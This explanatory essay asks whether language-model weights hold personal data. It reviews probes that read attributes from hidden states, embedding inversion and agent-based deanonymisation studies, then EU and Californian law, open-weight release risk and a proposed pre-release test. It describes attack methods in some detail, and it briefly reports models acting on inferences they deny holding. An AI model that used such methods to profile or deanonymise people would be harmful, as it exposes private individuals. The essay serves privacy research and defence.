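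The dataset covered eight attributes of 520 users, according to *SPARC* (2026), which examines similar leaks in speech. The researchers did not publish the dataset because the profiles are sensitive. Later work often uses SynthPAI instead, a set of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reached 86.7% on SynthPAI with a system that traces each conclusion to particular posts. With such a system, a user could find and edit the few posts that reveal an attribute.

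Results are much worse for ordinary conversations with chatbots. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 8,000 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described themselves in a survey. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to choose each user's characteristics from short lists. Kimi did better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer only for gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). For religion, it scored 59% against a baseline of 60%.

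The gap probably reflects differences in the evidence more than differences in the models. A Reddit user may leave years of posts. People labelled those profiles by hand, presumably where the posts contained clues. The chatbot users reported their religion whether or not they had mentioned anything related to it. If Velmose asks for help with a spreadsheet, his message may contain no clue that he is a Quaker.

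### When hidden states add something

For a given model, the hidden state *h* depends only on the text *x*. It therefore can't contain more information about an attribute *A* than the text does:

*I*(*h*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *A*)

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses this fact, which earlier researchers had noted, to set an upper limit on what a probe can achieve. Someone who has Velmose's message gains no further information about him from the model's hidden states, and can compute them anyway if the weights are public.

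The states might still make the information easier to extract, but there is little evidence that they do. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. At some later layers the probes usually beat simple guessing, but their accuracy was low. Comparing them with Kimi isn't fair, because the probes learned from labelled conversations, Kimi received none, and the researchers scored the two differently. Unlike the probes, Kimi also refused to answer for about 530 conversations, mostly on controversial topics.

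Hidden states and embeddings are much more useful to an attacker who doesn't have the text. If the attacker can reconstruct the text from them, a process called inversion, they can read it or give it to a language model, and they hardly need a separate probe for an attribute such as diabetes. A probe may still work where inversion fails, for example on the single embedding of a long document. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) covers attackers who can't run the model that made the embeddings. Its method translates the embeddings into the vector space of a model the attacker does have, then compares them with the embeddings of possible attributes. The method usually beat a simple baseline, including on medical records, but the baseline did about as well when the two models were closely related.

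### A model's picture of its user

Researchers also read a chatbot's hidden states to find out what it infers about the user, which the conversation alone can't reveal. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, and took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

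Garg checked whether the wording alone could explain the result. A simple classifier that counts short sequences of words and letters, without a language model, did about as well on the same conversations.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Counting words and letters | Chen and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
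| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was plain from the text. The classifier also relied partly on the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on conversations from one model and tested it on those from another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes that allowed this test. The probes' scores therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama has a picture of its user. Testing for one would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

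In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), researchers had a model fill in the gender of an invented user, who enjoys lifting heavy weights at the gym, in a Wikipedia-style information box. They then traced which of the model's neurons contributed to the answer. They cite earlier arguments that developers have an ethical duty to show users these inferences, which users may want to correct. Models can also act on assumptions they deny having, as Cywiński and colleagues found with models they had trained to conceal the user's gender.

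*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how models internally represent a user's expertise. The representation shifted when the prompt mentioned the user's gender, race or income. Income also affected the reading level of the replies, but gender and race had no significant effect on it, so someone who compared only the replies would have missed the effects of gender and race.

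## Whether model weights count as personal data

Suppose an employer applies a probe to a language model's activations for Hanne Oskarby's name, gets the result "Quaker" and writes it in her file. The note is clearly information about her, but it is less clear whether the model's weights are personal data. If they are, data protection law applies to everyone who stores or shares them, and Oskarby may have rights over them. Otherwise, the law covers the training data and the note but not the weights.

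### Four readouts about one person

Not every readout is an invasion of privacy. Imagine that the employer reads four things about Oskarby:

- **She has epilepsy.** This is true. She has told only her doctor, but a leaked file ended up in the training data.
- **She is a Quaker.** This is true, and the town newsletter printed it.
- **She has a conviction for fraud.** This is false, because the model has confused her with a namesake, but the employer believes it.
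- **She grew up in a Lutheran family.** This is true, but the probe only guessed it from her Danish name.

If privacy means secrecy, a person loses it when someone learns a true fact she had kept hidden. Only the epilepsy fits this definition, because the newsletter had already published her religion, the conviction never happened, and the employer could have guessed her family's religion without a model.

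If privacy is control over who gets information about you, the Quaker readout is a problem too, because Oskarby may have been happy for her neighbours to read the newsletter but never agreed to its use in training. The false conviction is also a problem if control includes a say in how others portray her. The guess about her family is harder to object to on this view, since nobody can control what other people infer from a name.

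On a third account, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information should flow in ways that suit the setting it came from. This best explains what is wrong with the Quaker readout. A newsletter is meant to tell neighbours about each other, and staff screening is a different setting, but a local historian who reads the same page probably does no harm. The account explains less about the false conviction, which involves no flow of real information about Oskarby. The employer obtained her name properly, so the main objection to the guess about her family is that the employer might use it to discriminate.

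Ordinary people's judgements seem closest to the control account. Staufer and Morehouse cite a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which whether respondents thought it appropriate to pass on data depended mostly on consent and anonymisation. Who received the data and why made little difference, which fits poorly with contextual integrity. Most participants in the name audit also wanted to be able to correct or erase what models produce about them, though few of the outputs bothered them.

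The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, rather than adopting any one of these accounts. The information can be secret or public, and true or false, so all four notes in the employer's file would probably qualify. Staufer and Morehouse would distinguish direct, indirect and inferred data from low-confidence guesses, but PPC Land (2026) reports that they would treat any consistent output about a person as personal data, even if it is wrong.

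The GDPR also prohibits using data about religion or health unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has clearly chosen to make public. Someone else wrote about Oskarby in the newsletter, so this exception probably doesn't cover her religion.

### When the EU treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such a model is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

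A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model has to meet two conditions:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

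Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider the cost and time involved, what other information is available, and how the technology is developing. They may also expect a public model to resist attacks better than one that only a company's employees can use.

A probe falls under the first condition because extraction, according to a footnote in the opinion, includes deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no use of its query interface. The EDPB also notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without protecting against someone who has direct access. Refusal training seems to fit that description, so it could help a developer meet the second condition but not the first.

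For someone who has downloaded a small open model, a probe is probably a means "reasonably likely to be used". The weights are free, the religions of many public figures are on record, and a linear probe takes little computing power to train. But the weights must also contain something to extract, and a guess from Oskarby's Danish name doesn't count, because it doesn't come from the text about her. For a person mentioned once in the training data, the likelihood of extracting a stored fact looks very small, but the opinion gives no figure for "insignificant".

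Because the conditions must hold for everyone, most large models would probably fail the test even if no one trained a probe. Llama 3.1 8B gives the birth dates of public figures quite reliably, and public figures have data protection rights too. A finding that a model isn't anonymous is therefore almost no evidence of whether it has stored Oskarby's religion.

Probes matter more for a model that seems to pass when tested only with queries. An unlearned model whose hidden states still contain the facts it was meant to forget could meet the second condition, on queries, but fail the first, on direct extraction. The EDPB lists attribute inference among the attacks developers might test for, and cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

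### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reached the opposite conclusion. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data. In its view, training on personal data must still comply with the law, and people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The paper notes that Denmark's authority, which would be Oskarby's, took a similar view in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report.

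The argument that model weights are not personal data starts with tokens. A model splits the invented name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and never stores it whole. It learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German spelling rather than about Mia Müller. This is true of the tokens but leaves out how the model's layers combine them. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, the hidden states for invented names contained attributes that had been assigned at random, so the model could not have inferred them from general patterns of language.

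Hamburg's next premise is that training turns text into abstract patterns and loses the references to individuals. HmbBfDI rejects the comparison of weights to an encrypted file because no key can restore all the training data. It is right about that, and the premise may well hold for a newsletter that the model saw once. But recovering one person's phone number doesn't require restoring everything else, and the Pythia models could complete some phone numbers exactly.

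Hamburg's central legal premise concerns the words "relating to" in the definition of personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has found that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers can be personal data. In Hamburg's reading, each of these points to a particular person or to something connected with one, while tokens and the numerical relationships between them do not. If so, the weights don't meet the "relating to" requirement and aren't personal data, however easily someone could extract a name or a birth date from them.

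The EDPB disagrees, arguing that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, and that this is particularly true of a model's parameters. It adds that extracted data can be personal even if it is inaccurate. No single weight is about Oskarby, as Hamburg says, but if the weights together return the right birth date for a name, and wouldn't have done so without text about that person, it is hard to deny that they connect the name to the date.

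The paper also argues that a match between a model's output and its training data may be a coincidence, and that checking this requires the training data. This is a fair warning about any single readout, but it is less convincing about models in general, because experiments with planted biographies have ruled out coincidence by comparing people included in the training data with people left out of it. An employer can also harm Oskarby by acting on an unchecked readout.

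Hamburg's last premise relies on the Court of Justice's rule that a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't require disproportionate time, cost or labour. HmbBfDI doubts that attacks on language models meet this test, because they take expertise and the attacker may have to defeat technical safeguards, which could be a crime in Germany. It dismisses a published cost of $200 for one attack because that figure covers only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

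These points apply more to attacks on a chat service than to reading open weights. The developer has published the files, so a person who runs the model and saves its hidden states doesn't seem to break into anything. The cost argument also weakens as tools improve, and the EDPB tells authorities to take such progress into account.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. It argues that a model contains only the personal data it has memorised, usually because the data appeared often in training, and that a prompt is the means of accessing it. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This position fits the experimental evidence better than Hamburg's, since models do store facts about celebrities but may have stored nothing about Oskarby. Someone with white-box access could also use a probe to access memorised data.

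Not all German authorities share Hamburg's view. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word or in substance.

The disagreement also affects companies that use someone else's model. Hamburg holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training. The EDPB says that if the model still contains personal data, authorities should consider whether the company using it properly checked how the developer trained it.

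### France's guidance and its testing tools

In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the French authority, the CNIL, turns the EDPB's test into a procedure. Developers first look for warning signs, such as names in the training data, repeated passages, rare cases, many parameters relative to the amount of data, or a lack of differential privacy. In most cases they must then attack their own model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL gives a language model trained on unmodified internet text as an example of a model that needs these tests.

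If an attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that it works on every type of training data, or keep testing to measure the risk for each type. Measuring each type matters when some data are more sensitive than others. For example, a hospital might find that simple queries extract public web text from its model and want to know whether the medical reports it used for fine-tuning are equally exposed.

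The CNIL treats both repeated and rare data as likely to be memorised first. The *Hubble* experiments strongly support this for repetition but give less reason to worry about rarity alone. However, *Hubble* did not insert data about unusual people among data about ordinary ones.

The guidance mentions white-box attacks, in which someone identifies people from the model's parameters. The tests it suggests include recitation, reconstruction and membership inference (checking whether particular data were in the training set). The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't name probes for attributes. A developer could run every listed test without checking whether hidden states reveal anyone's religion.

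The use of a system built around a model that isn't anonymous may also fall outside the GDPR if attacks on the system fail. One recommended protection is to give users no way to reach or recover the model itself, which a developer who publishes the weights can't do.

Developers should repeat their analysis as attacks improve. If someone does extract personal data, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it did a thorough analysis and nobody could have foreseen the attack, but in serious cases the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

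Few companies have the expertise to run these tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build a shared software library for privacy audits of models. It attributes the slow adoption of existing attacks to scattered research and a lack of standard methods. In March 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the library, which tests whether someone can extract data from a model or re-identify people.

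A second tool, Genmod, traces which open models descend from which. If one model has memorised personal data, its fine-tuned or merged descendants may have kept it too. CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes an August update that allows weekly refreshes from public records on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The tool shows which other models to examine, but doesn't detect memorised data.

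### A proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. For instance, a library can identify a reader from a library card number, but a stranger who finds the card may not be able to.

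The same weights file could then be personal data for a company with probes and labelled examples, but not for a clinic that uses the model only to summarise letters. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the change and argues that it would have written into law what the Court of Justice had already decided in *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

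The national governments sided with Wiewiórowski. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) that keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and that negotiations will follow. As of December 2026, the existing definition and the court's rulings on it still apply.

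The governments' text would also let developers train models on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest in doing so. This provision wouldn't settle whether the finished weights contain personal data, because it concerns whether training is lawful.

Courts hearing copyright cases have reached different conclusions about what model weights contain. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics which OpenAI's models could reproduce were present in the models' parameters. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither settles whether weights are personal data, because copyright protects wording, and a model could learn that Oskarby is a Quaker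 without being able to reproduce a line of the newsletter.

### California's answer

California settled part of the question in 2024, when Assembly Bill 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to provide that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. In Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, responded to Hamburg's paper by calling it "fascinating" that anyone could think models don't store private data.

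A model that refuses one question about a person's religion but answers another is surely capable of outputting the information. It is less clear whether the amendment covers a model that never outputs the fact when a probe can still read it from the hidden states, because the model computes the hidden states but the probe produces the readout. The EDPB's test avoids this difficulty because it covers extraction as well as queries.

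Unlike the GDPR, the Californian act also excludes much publicly available information. If a local newsletter had printed the religion of a Californian in Oskarby's position, the act might therefore not protect that information, even if the model had stored it.

### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased. According to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, the French data protection authority says that people can exercise these rights over training data and over models that aren't anonymous, but accepts that this may be difficult.

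**Access** is easiest for the training data, which a developer can search for Oskarby's name. For the weights, the developer could run probes and send her the readouts. But if the model has stored nothing about her, this would create a new and possibly false claim about her religion. The developer would also need to rule out namesakes. A data protection attorney whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended that an audit record the date, model version, exact prompts and how stable the results are, so that someone could use the audit to support an erasure request. A readout would need the same details, along with results for comparable invented names.

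**Correction** could mean changing what the model outputs about a person or what it has stored. If a model outputs a claim that Oskarby has a fraud conviction, the developer could train it to stop. But if it wrongly infers that she is a Lutheran, correcting the inference would mean training it on the fact that she is a Quaker. Oskarby would probably prefer the wrong inference or no answer, because the weights would then contain a sensitive fact that may not have been there before, and someone with a probe might be able to read it.

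**Erasure** is harder for a model than removing a link from a search engine. A developer can filter the output, try to unlearn the fact, or retrain the model without the newsletter. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, unlearning may leave the fact in the hidden states, and retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive. The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules against producing personal data to filters based on a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A blacklist would itself be sensitive, since it would name people who wanted something removed.

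European institutions have differed on how far the difficulty of complying with data protection rules excuses a developer. In May 2024 an EDPB task force on ChatGPT wrote that developers cannot justify breaking the rules by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. A May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus was more lenient about sensitive data. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, if erasing such data would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to protect the data from further use. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could try to do this with filters and access controls, but if a model's weights have been released, these would not restrict anyone who had already downloaded them.

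None of these rights works well against a guess based on someone's group. If a model has learned only that people with Danish names are often Lutheran, its weights contain nothing about Oskarby to erase, and removing the association would change its answers about everyone with a Danish name. She would have a stronger claim against the employer who wrote the guess in her file.

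## What follows for releasing open weights

An employer who wants to know Hanne Oskarby's religion may not need a probe, because the newsletter could still be online and an AI agent could find it in a few minutes. The argument against releasing weights therefore depends on the last part of its fifth premise, that the decoded answer is not already easy to obtain. Its conclusion also requires that the weights add to what an attacker could do without them.

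### What changes on release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five differences between open and closed models. More people can obtain an open model, modify it freely and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw it or see how people use it.

With open weights, someone investigating Oskarby mainly gains unlimited attempts. They can run the model on thousands of sentences containing her name, save every hidden state and try one probe after another. They may also avoid refusals entirely, because developers often publish the base model too. Google DeepMind, for instance, released Gemma 4 in both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions.

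Publishing weights is also irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. A hosting site can stop offering a file, but people can keep their copies and pass them on, and a corrected version helps only if they switch to it. If Oskarby left the Quakers, the developer couldn't update the copies people already had.

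Personal information is easier to remove from web pages than from downloaded weights. *Profiling for Pennies* helped volunteers send erasure requests to websites that had published information about them, and got both the original pages and later copies removed. For downloaded weights, there is no list of the people who would have to receive such a request.

### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that debates about open models should focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. They propose six questions, which one can apply to Oskarby's case:

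1. What is the threat? An employer wants to pick out the Quakers from a list of job applicants and hires someone to train a probe.
2. How large is the risk without open models? The employer can already search for each applicant or send an agent to do it.
3. What defences exist? The law restricts what the employer may do with the answer, and websites can take pages down.
4. What do open models add? They give access to hidden states, but nobody seems to have measured how many more people this exposes.
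5. How easy is it to defend against the addition? Developers can limit what a model learns before release. Afterwards, they can do very little.
6. What is uncertain? It is unclear how much large models retain from a few mentions, and how much better the tools for reading them will become.

Kapoor and colleagues examined one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Reading personal attributes was not one of the seven kinds. They themselves judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities but considerable for making sexual images of people without their consent. The second case is closer to Oskarby's because it targets particular people with software that runs on a home computer. But such images already had documented victims, and hidden-state readouts don't seem to have any.

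Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with existing tools, but they warn that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can modify the model afterwards. Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases. If an earlier open model had already learned Oskarby's religion, the developers of the next one could truthfully say that their model added almost nothing. Every later developer could say the same, even though each model also learns from newer pages about other people. A fair assessment would therefore compare a new model both with the models already available and with a world without open models.

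### What an agent can find

*Profiling for Pennies* tested an agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent started with only a person's name and main affiliation. When it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person for less than $3 per person, and 93% of the facts were correct. Human experts found about 15 per person in a similar amount of time. An agent using another model found about 68 facts per person for 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who confirmed that 92% were correct.

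In one case, a language model inferred a volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income from posts about cafes and restaurants. No single page contained this information, so a search for any one fact would have missed it.

Without web access, four of the five models got no facts right about the computer scientists, and the fifth got fewer than 7% right. Three models refused most of the requests, but DeepSeek V3, which has open weights, always answered and was always wrong. Almost all the correct facts about these people had therefore come from search. However, the researchers only questioned the models and did not examine their hidden states.

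More recent models seem to have stored more. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) selected 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They then asked other models to name each interviewee. Without web search, three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) correctly named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees.

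The correct full names are strong evidence that large open models store facts about people, because a guess based on someone's group would hardly ever produce one. But the people in the study had sought publicity, and some may be well known. The study also gave models details and asked for a name, whereas Oskarby's employer already has her name and wants one more detail. The only closed model tested without search was the small GPT-4.1 Mini, which named 2.8% of the people, so the study doesn't show that open models store more than closed ones of similar size.

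With web search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. In somewhat under half of these successes, the model searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any search result. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, the models still got about 80% of them right. So the models had often recalled a name and used the web to confirm it. Someone who got the readout "Quaker" for Oskarby could likewise check it by searching for her name together with "Quaker". A readout too weak to rely on by itself might therefore still be useful.

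Closed models can also do this. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave an agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers note that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They believe skilled investigators could use the same clues, and that the main change is the lower cost. They also doubt providers can block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising. If they are right, publishing weights removes a safeguard that was not very effective.

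### Three people and three tools

The table gives a rough judgement of what each tool could find, based on these results and on the experiments with planted biographies.

| Person | Search engine | Research agent | Hidden-state reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Most public facts, with sources | A detailed profile for a few dollars | Many of the same facts, without sources |
| Person with few mentions, all still online | The right page, if the user tries the right words | Probably the page, and conclusions drawn from several others | Mostly group guesses |
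| Person whose page was taken down | Usually nothing | Perhaps an archived copy or indirect clues | Possibly the fact, if the model retained it |

For celebrities, the weights add almost nothing. For Oskarby, if the newsletter is still online, an agent is much more likely than a probe to find her religion, and can also show where the information came from.

The weights could add the most information when a page has disappeared. But *Profiling for Pennies* notes that web archives and mirror sites often keep deleted pages, and the models in *Hubble* retained hardly anything from a single biography. If the newsletter was the only source and no copy survives, probably none of the three tools can recover Oskarby's religion.

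The most worrying case is information that many sites copied before it was taken down. Suppose a hundred sites posted a leaked list of a clinic's patients and later removed it. A model trained on those copies could have learned each name and diagnosis through repetition, even though a search today would find nothing. The premises about storage and availability could then both hold. Developers could reduce the risk by removing known leaks from the training data.

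A hidden-state reader could also make it cheaper to investigate a long list of people, because it needs only one short run of the model per person. The hypothetical probe described earlier flagged 1,350 of 10,000 people, including 400 of the 500 who had the attribute. At $3 per person, having an agent investigate all 10,000 would cost $30,000. Investigating only those flagged would cost $4,050, and the agent could weed out some of the false flags. But the probe could save this money without reading stored facts. If an attribute is closely tied to nationality, a simple list of surnames might save nearly as much.

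### Reasons to publish weights

Nearly all the experiments with probes, relation operators and unlearning described so far used models that anyone can download, so without open weights there would be very little evidence on this subject. Researchers outside AI companies used open models to discover that supposedly deleted facts can remain in hidden states, and to develop defences such as PARS. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier experiments.

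Open weights also protect some people's privacy. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop can ask about their insulin pump without sending the message, or any vector computed from it, to a company. A hospital can likewise summarise patients' letters on its own computers.

These benefits don't all require the same kind of release. Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers and auditors access first, which would allow much of the outside scrutiny without making the weights public. That wouldn't help Velmose, who needs his own copy of a model that can read his message and understands diabetes. The model doesn't need to have memorised facts about private people, so the case for local use supports publishing capable models while keeping as much personal information as possible out of them.

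### Reasons to hold back

The people who benefit from a release are often not those who bear the risk. Velmose can choose whether to download a model, but Oskarby had no say in whether the newsletter became training data. After the volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* saw their profiles, 75% said the profiles contained information that someone had published without their consent. All of them felt they had no control over it.

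*When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), an interview study of doxxing on social media in mainland China, describes similar feelings. Doxxing means exposing someone's personal information to harm them. Participants felt unable to defend themselves against attackers with better tools, and one said, "They just run a bit of code and pull up all your info." Participants also worried that AI could produce convincing but false material about them. These responses suggest how people might react to readouts from hidden states, though the study did not cover them.

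The marginal-risk argument leaves out the harm from false readouts if we count only what the weights help an attacker find out. If the employer rejects Oskarby because of a false readout about a fraud conviction, she is harmed even though the weights revealed no real conviction. She could dispute the page that a search result points to, but a readout has no source.

Models can be very confident about such mistakes. In Wen and Li's test, 99% of the names that DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed with very high confidence were right when it had web search, but only 55% were right when it didn't. Staufer and colleagues also found that models made confident errors, which were most evident for invented names.

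Cruder tools also guess wrong, so releasing weights increases the harm from false guesses only if people trust the readouts more or use them more often. That seems likely, because a readout that labels someone a Quaker looks like a record even when it is only a guess. Neither side can yet quantify the effect.

### What developers check before release

Google uses the same recitation test for its closed and open models. Its tool for detecting personal information found none in the text memorised by the closed models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the same result as in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. The tool's broad rules tend to flag too much, so this result is reassuring about recitation, but not about facts a model could state in new words.

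The model described in *VaultGemma* showed no detectable memorisation of its training text, even though it uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, which did memorise some text. This suggests that differential privacy prevented the memorisation. But the developers tested passages sampled evenly across their data sources, and most of these passages probably appear only a few times, so the result is weaker evidence about text that appears often.

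None of these tests examines hidden states, and no developer of an open model seems to have reported probing them for facts about people before release. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to weights and internal states, but mainly to find dangerous capabilities. Their lists of misuse and accident risks don't include memorised personal data. Wen and Li argue that developers should test before release whether a model can identify people from anonymised text. That test would be a useful addition, but it would also measure only the model's outputs.

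### A workable test

A developer could check for stored attributes by planting invented people in the pre-training data, as the *Hubble* team did. This would extend the test of refusal training proposed earlier, and could work as follows:

1. **Invent the people.** Give them names typical of real countries, and check that no real person has the same name. Otherwise the test could create false information about someone.
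2. **Choose several kinds of attribute.** Religion has few possible values, occupation has many, and an identity number is different for everyone. Some people's religion should not be the one their name suggests.
3. **Vary the exposure.** Randomly assign each person to have 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 short texts spread through the training data. Some people's texts should repeat the same wording, and others' should vary it.
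4. **Train the model as usual.** Include refusal training, and keep the base model for comparison.
5. **Build the tools on some people and score them on others.** Train probes and relation operators on one group, use a second to choose layers and settings, and measure accuracy on a third. No person should appear in more than one group.
6. **Question the model too.** Ask about the third group in several wordings, and have the base model complete sentences about them.

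The people with no texts are the invented-name controls. Since the developer assigns texts at random, any clear difference between them and the others must come from what the model learned about individuals. Two differences matter most:

stored signal = accuracy for people with texts − accuracy for people without texts

hidden gain = accuracy of the best internal tool − accuracy of the best questioning method

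The first shows whether the model has stored anything that the tools can read. The second shows how much an auditor would miss by only asking the model questions. Hu and colleagues define a similar gap for unlearning, as the error in a model's normal replies minus the error after an auditor with full access tries to recover the answers. They treat the measured gap as a minimum, because a better auditor might recover more.

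The test needs many people to detect the small effect of a single mention. If a tool is right about a share *p* of people, and there are *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With an accuracy of 35% and 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 2.1 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 18,000 people per group. This is feasible, since 18,000 texts of 200 tokens each come to 3.6 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the 15 trillion used for a model like Llama 3.

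Average accuracy can also hide serious exposure of a few people. Suppose the religion of one person in a hundred is perfectly readable, while the tools can only guess for everyone else. The average would rise by less than 1 point, but an attacker could look only at the most confident readouts. For six of the systems with web search that Wen and Li tested, between 18% and 45% of all answers were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of high-confidence answers. The developer should score confident readouts separately and report how often the tools give confident readouts for people with no texts.

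### When to delay a release

The developer should set the limits before seeing any results. One reasonable rule is to delay the release if the tools read a sensitive attribute clearly better for people with four or fewer texts than for the controls. Another is to delay it if most of the confident readouts are right for people whose religion differs from the one their name suggests. These people are the closest match to Oskarby, and an attacker might not find their information elsewhere. A strong result only for people with 64 texts would be less alarming, unless the training data included widely copied leaks.

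If the hidden gain is large, the developer can't use the model's refusals as evidence that the information is safe. A small gain is reassuring only if the stored signal is also small, because questioning the base model might reveal as much as a probe would.

Staufer and colleagues warn that audits not tied to a remedy may find problems that nobody fixes. Here, the developer could remove more personal information from the data and retrain, use differential privacy, or keep the weights private. Developers can already delay a release for testing. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Privacy testers could work during the same period before release.

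The test would still miss some risks. Real pages about a person are more varied than planted texts, and several harmless ones may together reveal something that none of them states. Because the invented people have unique names, the test can't measure how often a readout describes a better-known namesake. Someone could fine-tune the released model on a leaked database, adding facts that weren't there when the developer tested it. Better tools may eventually read facts that today's probes and operators miss. Even if the developer repeats the test with those tools, it can't take back the copies already released.
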